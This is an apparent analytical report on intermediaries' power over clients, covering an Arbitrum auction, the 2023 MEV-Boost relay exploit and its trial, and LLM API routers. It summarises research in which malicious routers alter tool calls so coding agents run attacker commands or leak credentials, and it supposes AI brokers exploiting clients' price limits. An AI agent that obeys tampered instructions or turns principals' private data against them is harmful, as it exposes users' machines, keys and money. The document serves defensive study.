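The profits are before payments for the lane. Across all trades, both firms lost money over the three months, although each was about $1 million ahead on its winning trades alone. Mamageishvili and colleagues prefer to leave out the losing trades because some may have served another purpose, such as rebalancing a portfolio. But if many of them were failed arbitrage, leaving them out overstates arbitrage profit. The three-month data also omit about 9% of blocks, which could explain Selini's small loss but probably not Wintermute's.

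Messias and Ferreira Torres estimate that over the full year, Wintermute earned 2,267 ETH from fast-lane arbitrage and paid 1,079 ETH for access, while Selini earned 2,648 ETH and paid 1,009 ETH. These totals seem to include losing trades, since Wintermute's median trade shows a tiny loss. Both firms therefore probably earned more from the lane than they paid for it.

The position value is smaller than these earnings, because the firms could also trade without the lane. In early February 2026, Selini earned more in total, and more per trade, through the regular queue. But a firm that loses the auction faces a rival with a 200-millisecond lead, so a firm's bid reflects both what it could gain with the lane and what it would lose if a rival had it.

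### Bidding before the minute begins

Bidders must commit at least 15 seconds before the minute starts, so their bids show how well traders can predict the value of a head start. The table shows the correlation between the highest bid and later profit, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Both studies counted only winning trades.

| | August 2025 | August 2025 to 12 February 2026 |
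|---|---|---|
| One minute, Wintermute | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One minute, Selini | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| One hour, amounts | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| One hour, ranks | – | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.32 means bids account for only about a tenth of the minute-to-minute variation in profit. Even the variance of the ETH price during a minute explained only a third of the variation in profit from ETH trades, and bidders don't know that variance in advance.

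The hourly figures for August look much better but overstate the bidders' foresight. An hour contains 60 auctions, and in most of them traders bid after seeing how profitable the earlier minutes were. Mamageishvili and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between bids and the previous minute's profit, compared with 0.27 for the minute being auctioned. Bidders who only followed recent profits would produce a high hourly correlation without predicting anything.

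Over the longer period, the hourly correlation between amounts was only 0.40, although the ranks still matched well. Traders could tell a busy hour from a quiet one but could not predict how large the profits would be. Stichler found a similar pattern in Ethereum's block payments, where ranks were easier to predict than amounts.

Bidders also have to allow for each other's errors. Suppose two firms estimate the value of the same minute at $10 and $20. The firm with the higher estimate wins, but it is also more likely to have overestimated. In the standard model, a bidder with estimate x therefore bids

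b(x) = E[value | own estimate = x, strongest rival's estimate = x].

A bidder offers what a minute of access to the lane would be worth on average if its strongest rival had made the same estimate. With enough competition, the prices can be a reasonable guide to the lane's average value, even though they are wrong for most individual minutes.

### When the bidders stop competing

Kairos bids for whole minutes and resells access one transaction at a time. In principle, resale could make prices more informative, because customers pay after they have seen an opportunity. But in February 2026 Kairos introduced a dedicated service for arbitrage with centralised exchanges, and customers pay for it off-chain.

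On 12 February, Wintermute and Selini stopped competing in the auction and began going through Kairos. Over the next six days Kairos won 99.6% of the auctions, usually bidding 0.004 ETH and paying only slightly more than the 0.001 ETH reserve. On the night of 17 February, an unidentified bidder began bidding 0.00397 ETH in every auction, just below Kairos's usual bid. The new bidder rarely won, but Kairos now paid almost four times as much for the same head start.

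Arbitrum raised the reserve to 0.0075 ETH the next day, and over the following week only 194 minutes received any bids. After it restored the old reserve on 25 February, Wintermute and Selini resumed bidding, but mostly at low prices. The second-highest bid, which sets the price, was typically 14.8% of the highest, compared with 62.7% in early February. The two firms' arbitrage profits stayed broadly similar, so a fall in the lane's value does not explain the drop.

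*Just-in-Time Resale* considers whether Kairos made the lane more useful. If it had, more kinds of searchers should have appeared and total profits should have risen, but there was little sign of either. The evidence fits weaker competition better, although it does not show that the firms made an agreement.

The highest bid is an unreliable substitute for the price paid. Highest bids rose from 13.6% of the two firms' arbitrage profits in early February to 36.3% after 25 February, while the price paid fell from 7.4% to 6.0%. In a second-price auction, a bidder that expects little competition can bid high without paying more. Kairos paid about $151,000 for access between 1 February and 12 March and received only $8,000 in visible payments. Wintermute and Selini made about $2.5 million on profitable trades during the minutes Kairos controlled, but what they paid Kairos is private.

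A reserve price that rises with volatility would rely less on competition. The same study tested a reserve of c × σ², where σ is the recent volatility of the ETH price and c is a constant. Assuming traders would have bid the same amounts under this rule, it would have recovered at least 80% of the sum of the highest bids between August 2025 and January 2026. This suggests that much of what bidders knew in advance was visible to anyone watching recent prices.

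Even in a competitive auction, bids would have reflected the value of an average minute, and a few opportunities were worth far more. The largest arbitrage that Messias and Ferreira Torres found in the fast lane earned 16.65 ETH, more than 3,000 times the average price of a minute. Kairos does not seem to trade for itself, but a reseller that did could sell access in ordinary moments and keep the fast lane to itself when it spotted a trade that large.

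## The validator that took 25 million dollars from sandwich bots in April 2023

An intermediary can sometimes create a large opportunity instead of waiting for one. On 2 April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who ran Ethereum validators, took about $25 million from three traders whose bots were trying to sandwich a set of orders. The brothers had placed those orders as bait. US prosecutors charged them with fraud in the country's first criminal case about MEV, and a judge acquitted them in November 2026. The two sides agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about the law.

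### Bait, bundles and a false header

Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), written by the organisation that maintains the most widely used relay software, dates the preparations to 16 March 2023. That day the brothers registered a validator, using an account funded through Aztec, a service that hides where money comes from. DL News' *Court dispatch* puts the number of validators they created at more than a dozen. Even on a network of a million validators, a dozen would get a slot about every 12 days. When one of theirs came up, they went through these steps:

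1. They sent eight purchases of little-traded tokens to the public mempool, according to BTC-ECHO, a German news site. The purchases had no slippage limit, so a bot could push the price up as far as its capital allowed.
2. Several bots built sandwiches around the purchases and sent them as private bundles to a builder, builder0x69. The builder put the bundles into a block and passed it to the relay ultra sound.
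3. At 11:29 pm UTC, the brothers' validator requested the block's header. The brothers changed two of its fields to zero and signed the result. One field identifies the previous block, and the other is a fingerprint of the ledger's new state.
4. The relay checked the signature, which was genuine, but not the two fields. It tried to publish the block, and the network rejected it as invalid. The relay sent the contents to the validator anyway.
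5. The brothers built a second block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own purchases with sales of the same tokens. They signed this block correctly and published it.

The zeros in the false header let the brothers see the block and also made the relay's copy invalid, so the brothers' own block had no competitor. A proposer that signs a valid header and then publishes a different block has to compete with the relay's copy, which has a head start in collecting other validators' votes.

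The bots had relied on their bundles staying intact, but the ledger does not enforce a bundle's order. Each transaction has its own signature and is valid on its own, so anyone who can read a bundle and publish a block can keep one part and change the rest. A builder's cooperation removes nearly all the risk from a sandwich only if nobody else sees the bundle before the block is final.

### More than the bots hoped to make

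The bots lost far more than the profit they were competing for. A pool like the one in the earlier examples, but with an obscure token in place of ETH, shows why. It charges no fees and is the only place where the token trades. Whoever set the trap has already bought 500 tokens from the pool for 666,667 USDC, leaving it with 1,000 tokens and 2,000,000 USDC.

The bait is an order to spend 100,000 USDC on tokens at any price. A bot spends 2,000,000 USDC to buy 500 tokens ahead of it. In the block the bot's operator expects, the bait pushes the price up further, and the bot then sells its 500 tokens for about 2,075,300 USDC, a profit of 75,300 USDC.

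In the substitute block, the owner of the bait instead sells 500 tokens right after the bot's purchase and collects 2,000,000 USDC. That sale brings the price back down, so the bot can get only 666,667 USDC for its own tokens. The bot loses 1,333,333 USDC, and the owner of the bait gains the same amount.

That gain is nearly 18 times the profit the bot expected. The bot would never offer a builder more than 75,300 USDC for its place in the block, so the auction price could not measure how much money was exposed. The brothers took the capital the bots had committed, not just the searchers' margins, which Weintraub and colleagues had thought too small to tempt miners into copying bundles.

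### The penalty

The protocol expelled the brothers' validator for signing two blocks in the same slot and took about 1 ETH of its deposit, leaving roughly 31 ETH. ETH traded at about $1,800 at the time, so $25 million was worth about 13,900 ETH. The table compares that sum with the penalty, the deposit and the block payments that earlier studies recorded between September 2022 and mid-2023.

| Yardstick | Amount (ETH) | The $25 million as a multiple |
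|---|---|---|
| Penalty | about 1 | 13,900 |
| Validator's whole deposit | 32 | 430 |
| Median payment for a block | 0.053 | 262,000 |
| Average payment for a block | 0.12 | 116,000 |
| Payment that 1 block in 100 exceeded | 1.36 | 10,200 |

Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million the day after the exploit. Using that figure instead of $25 million would lower every multiple by a fifth. The largest MEV-Boost payment on record from that period was about $3.1 million, an eighth of what the brothers took. Their one block was worth nearly 9% of what proposers had received through MEV-Boost in its first seven and a half months.

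In the inequality q × B + L ≥ G, the probability of detection q was 1, because anyone could compare the two signed blocks. But the forfeit B was only 1 ETH of the 32 ETH on deposit. The future income L was also small, because one validator earns about 1.3 ETH a year at the 4.2% annual return Natale and Moser used, and someone whose validator has been expelled can start another. The left side therefore came to a few ETH at most, while the gain G was 13,900 ETH.

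Losing the validator's whole 32 ETH deposit would not have changed the outcome. *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake*, an analysis by the crypto investment firm Paradigm, suggests reconsidering the penalty but warns that even losing that much may not deter a validator facing a very large opportunity for profit.

### What past payments would have missed

Block payments would have given almost no warning of a gain this size. The thicker-tailed of the two curves compared with those payments earlier, a power law with an index of 1.26, implies that a block worth 13,900 ETH occurs about once in 17 million blocks, or every six to seven years across the whole network. An operator with a dozen validators out of a million would wait more than half a million years for such a block, but the brothers published theirs 17 days after registering a validator.

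The curve fails because it models a slot's value as a random outcome of the market. The brothers needed only an ordinary slot, which they made valuable by buying tokens and placing bait orders. Ethereum announces proposers at least 6.4 minutes in advance, so the brothers could time the bait for their own slot. The timing was essential because the bait orders had no slippage limit and could easily have been sandwiched in anyone else's block.

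The rest of the value came from access to the bots' private purchases. Until the relay released the block's contents, the set of actions available to the brothers, A in the formal definition of MEV, did not include those purchases, and the bait alone was worth nothing to them. Once they had the signed purchases, they could extract about $25 million from the same ledger. The definition covers a single block, so it also leaves out their earlier preparations.

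The bots' operators could trade without trusting the proposer, but they had to trust the relay, which Flashbots describes as a trusted third party. A software flaw caused the relay to reveal the bots' private transactions, and somebody else made the profit. A bond set by comparing what an intermediary could gain by cheating with what it would forfeit does little to address this kind of failure, because a relay whose operator has no wish to cheat can still release information worth millions to another party.

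The amount of money the bots controlled and how readily they would risk it would have been a better guide to the possible loss than the profits from earlier attacks. The brothers could collect no more than the bots were willing to spend, and by leaving out a slippage limit they removed one of the main reasons for a bot to hold back. An estimate based on the capital exposed would still have been rough.

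Sandwich bots were still being baited after the relay was fixed. Protos, a crypto news site, reported that the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway lost $7.5 million in a different trap, which exploited permissions to spend the bot's tokens.

### The repair and its cost

Nobody seems to have mentioned the exploit publicly for almost seven hours. In Flashbots' timeline, the first public message about it appeared at 6:11 am UTC on 3 April. The ultra sound relay shut down at 7:47, a patch was ready at 10:06, and relays began installing it at 10:53. Most relays had the same flaw, so other validators could have tried the attack in the meantime.

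The patch made relays withhold a block's contents unless they had successfully published the block. It also required a change to the relays' networking software, which had been broadcasting blocks before checking them.

While working on the repair, the developers found a second weakness. A proposer could request a block so late in its slot that the relay could no longer publish it in time. The proposer would lose the slot but learn the block's contents, and if it also controlled the next slot, it could exploit them in that slot. That evening, relays began refusing requests made more than two seconds into a slot. Honest validators started to miss their slots, and the next day relays raised the limit to three seconds. An honest proposer may be late because it is far from the relay or is waiting for a higher bid, and the relay can't distinguish it from an attacker.

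The new checks also delayed the publication of blocks. Validators vote four seconds into each slot, and before the exploit, a header signed after three seconds usually left enough time for the block to reach them before the vote. Paradigm lists five changes that developers made in the following days, including a random delay of up to half a second. Each change made a block more likely to miss the vote. Meanwhile, some Ethereum software had begun to let a proposer discard the previous block if less than 20% of the voting weight supported it.

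In the worst hour, the network discarded 13 blocks, or 4.3%, about five times the normal number. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) reports that slots missed because of late proposals rose from roughly one an hour to several. If each discarded block cost its proposer 0.12 ETH from the auction and 0.034 ETH from the protocol, innocent proposers lost about 1.6 ETH, or $2,900, from the ten or so extra discarded blocks in the worst hour. A full week at that rate would have cost them about 270 ETH, or 2% of what the brothers took. The actual cost was probably much lower, because relays soon withdrew many of the changes.

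Missed blocks rose again after 12 April. Flashbots traced this rise to a bug in Prysm, one of the programs that validators run, so it wasn't an effect of the repair.

According to Flashbots' *Disclosure*, the person behind the exploit emailed the developers on 21 April about another way for a proposer to sign two blocks. In return, the sender asked to be called "low-carb-crusader" instead of "sandwich the ripper". Relay logs showed that nobody had used this method.

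Paradigm considered the most useful changes to be two checks made before broadcasting a block, one that the block is valid and one for a second block from the same proposer. These stopped the attack that used a false header, but a proposer could still sign a valid header, receive the block and try to win the race with a substitute. Paradigm notes that one design for moving the auction into Ethereum's protocol had the same weakness.

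### A trial without a verdict

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Protos also lists a charge of conspiracy to receive stolen property. The case depended on wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or its equivalent that could influence the person who receives it.

The trial opened in Manhattan on 15 October 2025. Raymond reports in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist* that a prosecutor described the scheme to the jury as a "high-speed bait-and-switch". A defence lawyer called it a new but legitimate strategy in a very competitive market.

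The prosecution relied on two apparent deceptions. The bait looked like a purchase but was replaced by a sale, and the signed header looked like a commitment to publish the builder's block. Prosecutors also argued that the brothers had presented themselves as honest validators. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, an opinion piece that sides with the defence, quotes the defence's reply that this was "a nonsensical allegation". The defence said the brothers had never posed as anything, because everything had happened in code that anyone could read.

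Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jury deliberated for three days and could not agree. International Business Times UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* quotes a juror who later told prosecutors that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us". Prosecutors wanted a second trial in 2026, and the brothers asked the judge to acquit them.

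### Did a signature promise anything?

At a hearing on that request, prosecutor Danielle Kudla argued that it did not matter whether Ethereum had terms of service, because nearly every step had been designed to trick the bots. The bots' owners had testified that they would never have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow. Kudla also pointed to MEV-Boost's specifications, which described the software as designed to stop validators from modifying blocks, and to how quickly Flashbots had fixed the flaw. She wanted a jury to decide whether this amounted to fraud.

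Patrick Looby, a lawyer for James Peraire-Bueno, replied that the bait included no promise about the order of transactions in the block. Judge Clarke asked him whether the penalty for validators worked like a rule. Looby called it merely a "disincentive", according to DL News.

Two advocacy groups supported the defence. One was Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy think tank, which wrote the *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory*. DL News reports that the group called the prosecution a "radical" attempt to "impose a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators, and warned that a conviction would scare people away from taking part in such systems.

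The other group, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), argued in its brief that criminal law must give fair warning. Anyone can become a validator by depositing ETH, without agreeing to any rules, and the protocol assumes that validators will pursue profit. The group argued that if Congress or a regulator wanted validators to follow a code of conduct, it should write one, and prosecutors should not infer one afterwards. It also accused the prosecutors of using wire fraud charges to get around limits that Congress and the courts had placed on the federal anti-hacking law.

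The argument about fair warning is the stronger of the two groups' arguments. The claim that validators are expected only to pursue profit is harder to accept without qualification, because the MEV-Boost auction is designed to stop proposers from stealing the contents of blocks, and the brothers had to defeat that protection. But building a protection into software does not necessarily mean that its users have promised each other to respect it.

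### The acquittal

Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 under Rule 29, which lets a federal judge end a case when the evidence can't support a conviction. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why she rejected both supposed deceptions.

The bait did not promise the bots a place in any particular bundle. The brothers' purchases were real orders, since they went through on the blockchain less than a minute later. According to BTC-ECHO, the judge observed that nobody who sends an order to the public mempool agrees to let a bot sandwich it.

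Prosecutors had not shown that a validator's signature on the header promised a valid block. The signature could equally have been a commitment to propose the block or accept a financial penalty. The relay also never checked the two false fields, so they did not influence its decision to release the block's contents, as UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) explains.

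The fewer checks an intermediary makes, the harder it is to prove that a false entry influenced it. The zeros in the header were essential to the theft because they kept the relay's block off the ledger. But wire fraud depends on whether a falsehood could influence its recipient, and the relay would also have released the block for a genuine signature on a true header.

Prosecutors had compared the bait to spoofing, in which a trader places orders he intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Judge Clarke distinguished the two because spoofing takes place on regulated exchanges whose rules prohibit it, and where placing an order implies that the trader means to carry it out. Protos reports that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". No comparable terms bound the brothers, and the evidence at trial described how the software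 worked rather than how its users had to behave.

She relied on an earlier case in the same court. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg manipulated the price of a token on Mango Markets, an on-chain trading and lending platform, and used his inflated holdings as collateral to withdraw more than $100 million. A jury convicted him, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the wire fraud conviction in May 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and failed to prove a false statement. Mango had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing". It did not formally require borrowers to repay or to keep enough collateral, so Eisenberg had made no false statement by taking the money.

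Judge Clarke concluded from that ruling that traders' expectations of how a crypto system will work are not promises made by other people. The cases differ in that Mango's program lent Eisenberg money under its ordinary rules, whereas the brothers had to get past a safeguard. Kudla had argued that the specifications and the quick repair distinguished the brothers' case. Judge Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the "spirit" of MEV-Boost's design but found no misrepresentation in it.

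The Second Circuit had reasoned similarly about David Finnerty, the New York Stock Exchange specialist. But the specialist firms were bound by exchange rules and had to pay for breaking them, even though the criminal cases failed. The traders who lost money in April 2023 had no such rules to invoke. Steptoe suggests that binding terms or clearer rules might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to spoofing. It expects similar difficulties with AI agents and other technologies that do not fit existing laws.

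Judge Clarke ruled only on the charges in the indictment, not on whether the brothers had acted morally or had committed some other crime. Her interpretation of the signature still matters to anyone who relies on a bond. If a validator's signature commits it either to publish the block or to pay the penalty, then the brothers paid the 1 ETH price of backing out.

Prosecutors have appealed the Eisenberg acquittal, and a reversal could undermine the reasoning that Judge Clarke borrowed from it, but that would probably not reopen the brothers' case. Eisenberg's jury found him guilty, and an appeals court can restore that verdict. The brothers' jury hung, and the constitutional rule against trying someone twice generally bars prosecutors from appealing an acquittal that follows a hung jury.

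## Services that relay requests between AI agents and models

Many AI agents depend on an intermediary with more power over its customers' messages than an Ethereum relay has. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that takes actions for someone with limited supervision. The agent's software often runs on the user's machine, while the model runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The intermediary, called an LLM API router, passes requests and answers between the two. Unlike AI agents that broker or schedule for others, a router is ordinary software run by a company, a volunteer or an anonymous seller.

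### Everything in plain text

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test:

1. The agent sends the router the developer's instructions, some of the code and a list of tools the model may use, such as the command line.
2. The router checks the developer's account, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider and forwards the request.
3. The model replies with a tool call, a structured instruction such as "run this test".
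4. The router records how many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) the exchange used, and passes the reply back.
5. The agent carries out the tool call on the developer's machine and sends the result to the model, again through the router.

Encryption protects requests on each connection, but not inside the router that relays them. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider. It therefore holds every prompt, answer and tool call in plain text, along with any passwords or keys in the files the agent has read.

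The router can also change what it passes on. Ethereum users sign their transactions, but no major model provider signs its tool calls, so an agent can't tell whether an instruction came from the model or from the router.

Developers accept this because one router account gives access to many models, and the router can switch providers when one fails. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, lists cheap tokens and avoiding geographical restrictions among the reasons people buy resold access. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 240 million downloads of the open-source router LiteLLM from one software library, though one user may account for many downloads.

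Routers can also form chains. A marketplace seller may buy access from a wholesaler that uses a third router. The developer chooses only the first router, but every router in the chain can read and change everything that passes through it.

### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) were the first to study systematically what routers do with this access. They bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

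*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives a detailed account of the study. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on realistic programming tasks. They executed every returned tool call on an isolated machine and watched for suspicious effects. They counted a router as malicious only if it replaced a tool call with a command or software that an attacker controlled. They also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to a small amount of ETH. If anyone later used these, someone along the route must have copied them.

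| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft of the planted ETH | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers inserted malicious code, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers drew their sample from grey markets, where problems are most likely. The paid group also had only 28 routers. Even if they had been a random sample, one malicious router among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

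The counts of credential use could overstate or understate theft by the routers under test. Another router further along the chain may have stolen the credentials that were used. A router that had copied a credential but not yet used it would not have been counted.

Two of the malicious routers were selective. One altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests, and the other acted only in certain sessions where the agent ran commands without asking the user. A short test would have missed both. A router's operator can choose when to misbehave, like the validator company that breaks its promise only for the most valuable blocks, so a clean record is weak evidence of how the router will behave when there is more to gain.

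A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 services with public prices and English-language websites that accepted cards or PayPal. The researchers screened 3,332 responses to requests about code and software setup and found no confirmed cases of malicious code. Four services returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later.

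The two results are compatible. If 2% of such services were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. The later study also sent single requests rather than running whole agent sessions, so it could have missed a router that acts maliciously only in a particular kind of session.

### Honest routers and borrowed keys

Even an honest router operator may expose its clients. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in places where router operators gather. Other people then used it to process 100 million tokens, including more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anyone who controls an account that relayed requests pass through may be able to see strangers' work.

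The researchers also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other services began sending their customers' traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent could run commands without asking for approval. The developers had probably never heard of the decoys, but the decoys' operator could have taken over most of those sessions by altering one command in each.

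Well-known software is vulnerable too. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. As in the relay failure of 2023, the attack did not require the people running the intermediary to be dishonest.

### Do agents carry out altered instructions?

Liu and colleagues counted routers that altered tool calls and showed that four popular agent programs accept an altered call as valid. Fu and colleagues later tested whether agents carry out such calls during real programming work, and in July 2026 reported results for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

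The researchers recorded each agent's ordinary run on a programming task, then replayed it with the same model responses but altered one at a randomly chosen point. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so they kept everything else fixed to ensure that any change in the agent's behaviour came from the altered response. They wrote 400 harmful actions, tried each on three tasks, and altered the responses in four ways, from crude to subtle.

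None of the agents blocked any harmful actions, even with stricter built-in settings. In some agents, a model reviews risky actions before they run, but the request for that review also went through the router. The tests excluded settings in which a person approves each step, so the result does not apply to human approval.

A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would also usually have missed the alterations. In a further test of Claude Code with four different models, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

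Adding a list of approved websites and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful actions. Adding a separate reviewing model, which the agent contacted without going through the router, stopped 39% to 64%. Both safeguards also blocked harmless actions, which made up 9% to 53% of what they stopped.

Liu and colleagues had found that a similar list blocked every harmful command in their basic test, but all of those commands were of a kind such a list can recognise. A quarter of Fu's examples were deliberately faulty code, which may not involve any unapproved website or package. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows about the list can get around it.

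The experiment used three tasks and a set of handmade actions, so it can't establish how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. It does show that a malicious router can access more than the traffic it carries. If the agent will run whatever command arrives, the router can get anything the agent can open on the developer's machine, including files that never appear in a prompt.

### How much could a router earn?

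Nobody has measured how much a router could steal. The only money stolen in the field study was planted ETH worth less than $50, a figure that reflects how little the researchers put in the wallet.

Billing comes closest to showing a measured gain. For identical requests, five of the 20 services in *What the Middleman Delivers* reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would add 2 to 30 cents to each request. The researchers could check account balances at six services and found that one charged for the extra tokens, but they do not accuse it of cheating. If the service added its own instructions to each request, it had to pay the provider for those tokens and may have gained nothing.

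A router could also charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. In the same study, seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the ten others answered factual questions differently from the official model. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the answers don't show which model produced them.

Much larger gains could come from what clients expose. An outsider sees none of it, so whatever a router can make from it is position value, just as it is for a stockbroker with a private order. A rough upper limit is

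position value ≤ Σᵢ (fᵢ + cᵢ + sᵢ),

added up over all clients i. Here f is the money that a client's exposed keys control, c is what a thief could get for its other credentials, and s is what its code and plans are worth to somebody else. Actual gains would be lower, because some thefts would fail and some clients would change their passwords in time.

Of credentials, trade secrets and ordinary answers, only credentials come with any data, which show how many were exposed but not what they would sell for. The decoys exposed about one credential for every 4.4 sessions. At that rate, 10,000 sessions would expose about 2,250, or fewer if the same clients kept returning. Trade secrets are harder to value because their price depends on finding a buyer. Even ordinary answers have some value. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes middlemen who use the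 traffic to distil models, or train one model on another's answers.

The potential gain also builds up over time. A sandwich attacker has to take its profit from a trade as the trade happens, but a router can copy credentials for months and then use them all in one night. Having more clients also makes it more likely that one of them is exceptionally valuable. Suppose a router has 1,000 clients and makes $4 a month in profit from each. If one client's agent can read the key to a wallet holding $1 million, that key is worth almost 21 years of the router's honest profit.

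For an anonymous marketplace seller, the left side of the bond inequality, q × B + L ≥ G, is small. The seller has usually posted no bond (B), and it risks little future income (L) because it can reopen under another name. The chance of detection (q) is also low because copying a credential leaves no trace in the traffic.

### Sealing the router

Since nobody can estimate G well enough to set a bond, it may be easier to make G smaller. Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that prevents its own operator from reading the traffic. Only a small program handles plain text, and it runs in an enclave, a sealed-off part of the computer similar to the secure hardware that BuilderNet uses. A session works like this:

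1. The operator publishes the small program's source code. The client checks the code and calculates a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. When a session begins, the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the program actually running in the enclave. This is called attestation.
3. Software on the client's machine compares the two fingerprints and sends nothing unless they match.
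4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list, and returns the answer unchanged.

The operator still manages accounts and billing, but it sees only encrypted data and details such as token counts. In the researchers' tests, every type of attack that worked on an ordinary router failed on AEGIS.

The delay is small compared with a call to a model, which takes about a second. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, compared with 3.7 for the same program outside an enclave, so the protection added about 2 milliseconds. Starting a session took another 12, and a very large request of 4 megabytes took an extra 183. The greater burden is probably the checking, which clients have to repeat whenever the program in the enclave changes.

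That check depends on the skill of the person or program doing it. The code is only 851 lines long, but when the researchers planted ten flaws in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. AEGIS also depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken into other enclaves. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted messages, which researchers have previously used to reconstruct text.

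By design, AEGIS leaves the operator some power. The operator can refuse requests, and because it still handles billing, AEGIS would not stop it from overcharging. The protection also ends at the next service that receives the request, so if that is another ordinary router, its operator can read everything.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) favours having the model provider sign its answers instead. An agent could then detect an altered tool call, but the router could still read every prompt and copy every key. Unlike AEGIS, signing also requires the providers' cooperation.

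Sealing the router removes most of what its operator could steal, which a bond does not do, so any bond still needed would mainly have to cover overcharging and refused service. Sealing would also limit the damage if someone broke into an honest operator's systems.

Getting operators to adopt enclaves is difficult. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that defences have to suit the incentives of users, router operators and providers. A company with a reputation to protect could advertise that it can't read its customers' code. But a seller that makes money from reading that code has no reason to install an enclave, and customers who choose the cheapest anonymous service are unlikely to insist on one.

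## AI agents as schedulers, routers and brokers

An LLM API router is supposed to pass messages on unchanged, so any decision it makes about their contents is an abuse. Other AI agents are meant to make decisions for people. One might decide whose job runs first on a shared cluster of chips, another might decide which agent gets a piece of work, and a third might decide how much to pay for goods that many clients want. Clients give such an agent private information so that it can decide well, and whoever controls the agent could use that information against them.

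### Three positions

A scheduling agent allocates limited computing capacity. Before a job starts, the agent has information about what the client wants to run, by when, and how much the client would pay to go sooner. It can move the job back, run its operator's own work first, or withhold the fact that a machine has become free. The harm to clients who wait varies a great deal. An hour's delay may not matter to a student, but it could make a forecast worthless to a trading firm that needed it before the market opened. When there is capacity to spare, control over the order is worth nothing, but the requests can still be valuable as information. For example, a trader might infer from a sudden large booking by a drug company that a clinical trial has produced results.

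An agent that assigns tasks to other agents works like an auctioneer. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, modelled on the auctions that fill advertising space on a web page within a tenth of a second. The exchange receives a user's request, sends it to several groups of agents, collects and ranks their bids, and selects a winner. Its operator could tell a favoured group which bid to beat, or send a rival the request too late. In the proposal's example, a business trip to Beijing with a budget of $3,000, the platform fee ranges from $215 to $365 depending on the bid, so an operator that kept the fee would have a stake in who won. A biased choice might leave the user with a worse or more expensive trip, and the losing agents would miss out on work.

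A purchasing agent negotiates for clients who tell it the most they would pay. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls such a limit a reservation price. The seller's reservation price is the least it would accept, and the two sides bargain over the range between the two prices. Normally neither side knows the other's limit, or even whether a deal is possible. An agent that buys for many clients knows all of their limits, and that information would be very valuable to a seller.

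### Ten clients and their price limits

Suppose ten clients each want one office chair of the same model and tell one purchasing agent the most they will pay. Their limits run from $100 to $190 in steps of $10 and total $1,450. The agent finds a supplier that will sell any number of chairs at $90 each.

An honest agent buys ten chairs for $900 and passes them on at cost, plus a fixed fee ignored here. The clients pay $550 less in total than they were prepared to. A dishonest agent buys the chairs for its operator and resells each one at the client's limit, so the operator gets the $550. The agent could also give the supplier the list of limits so that the supplier and the operator could split the $550.

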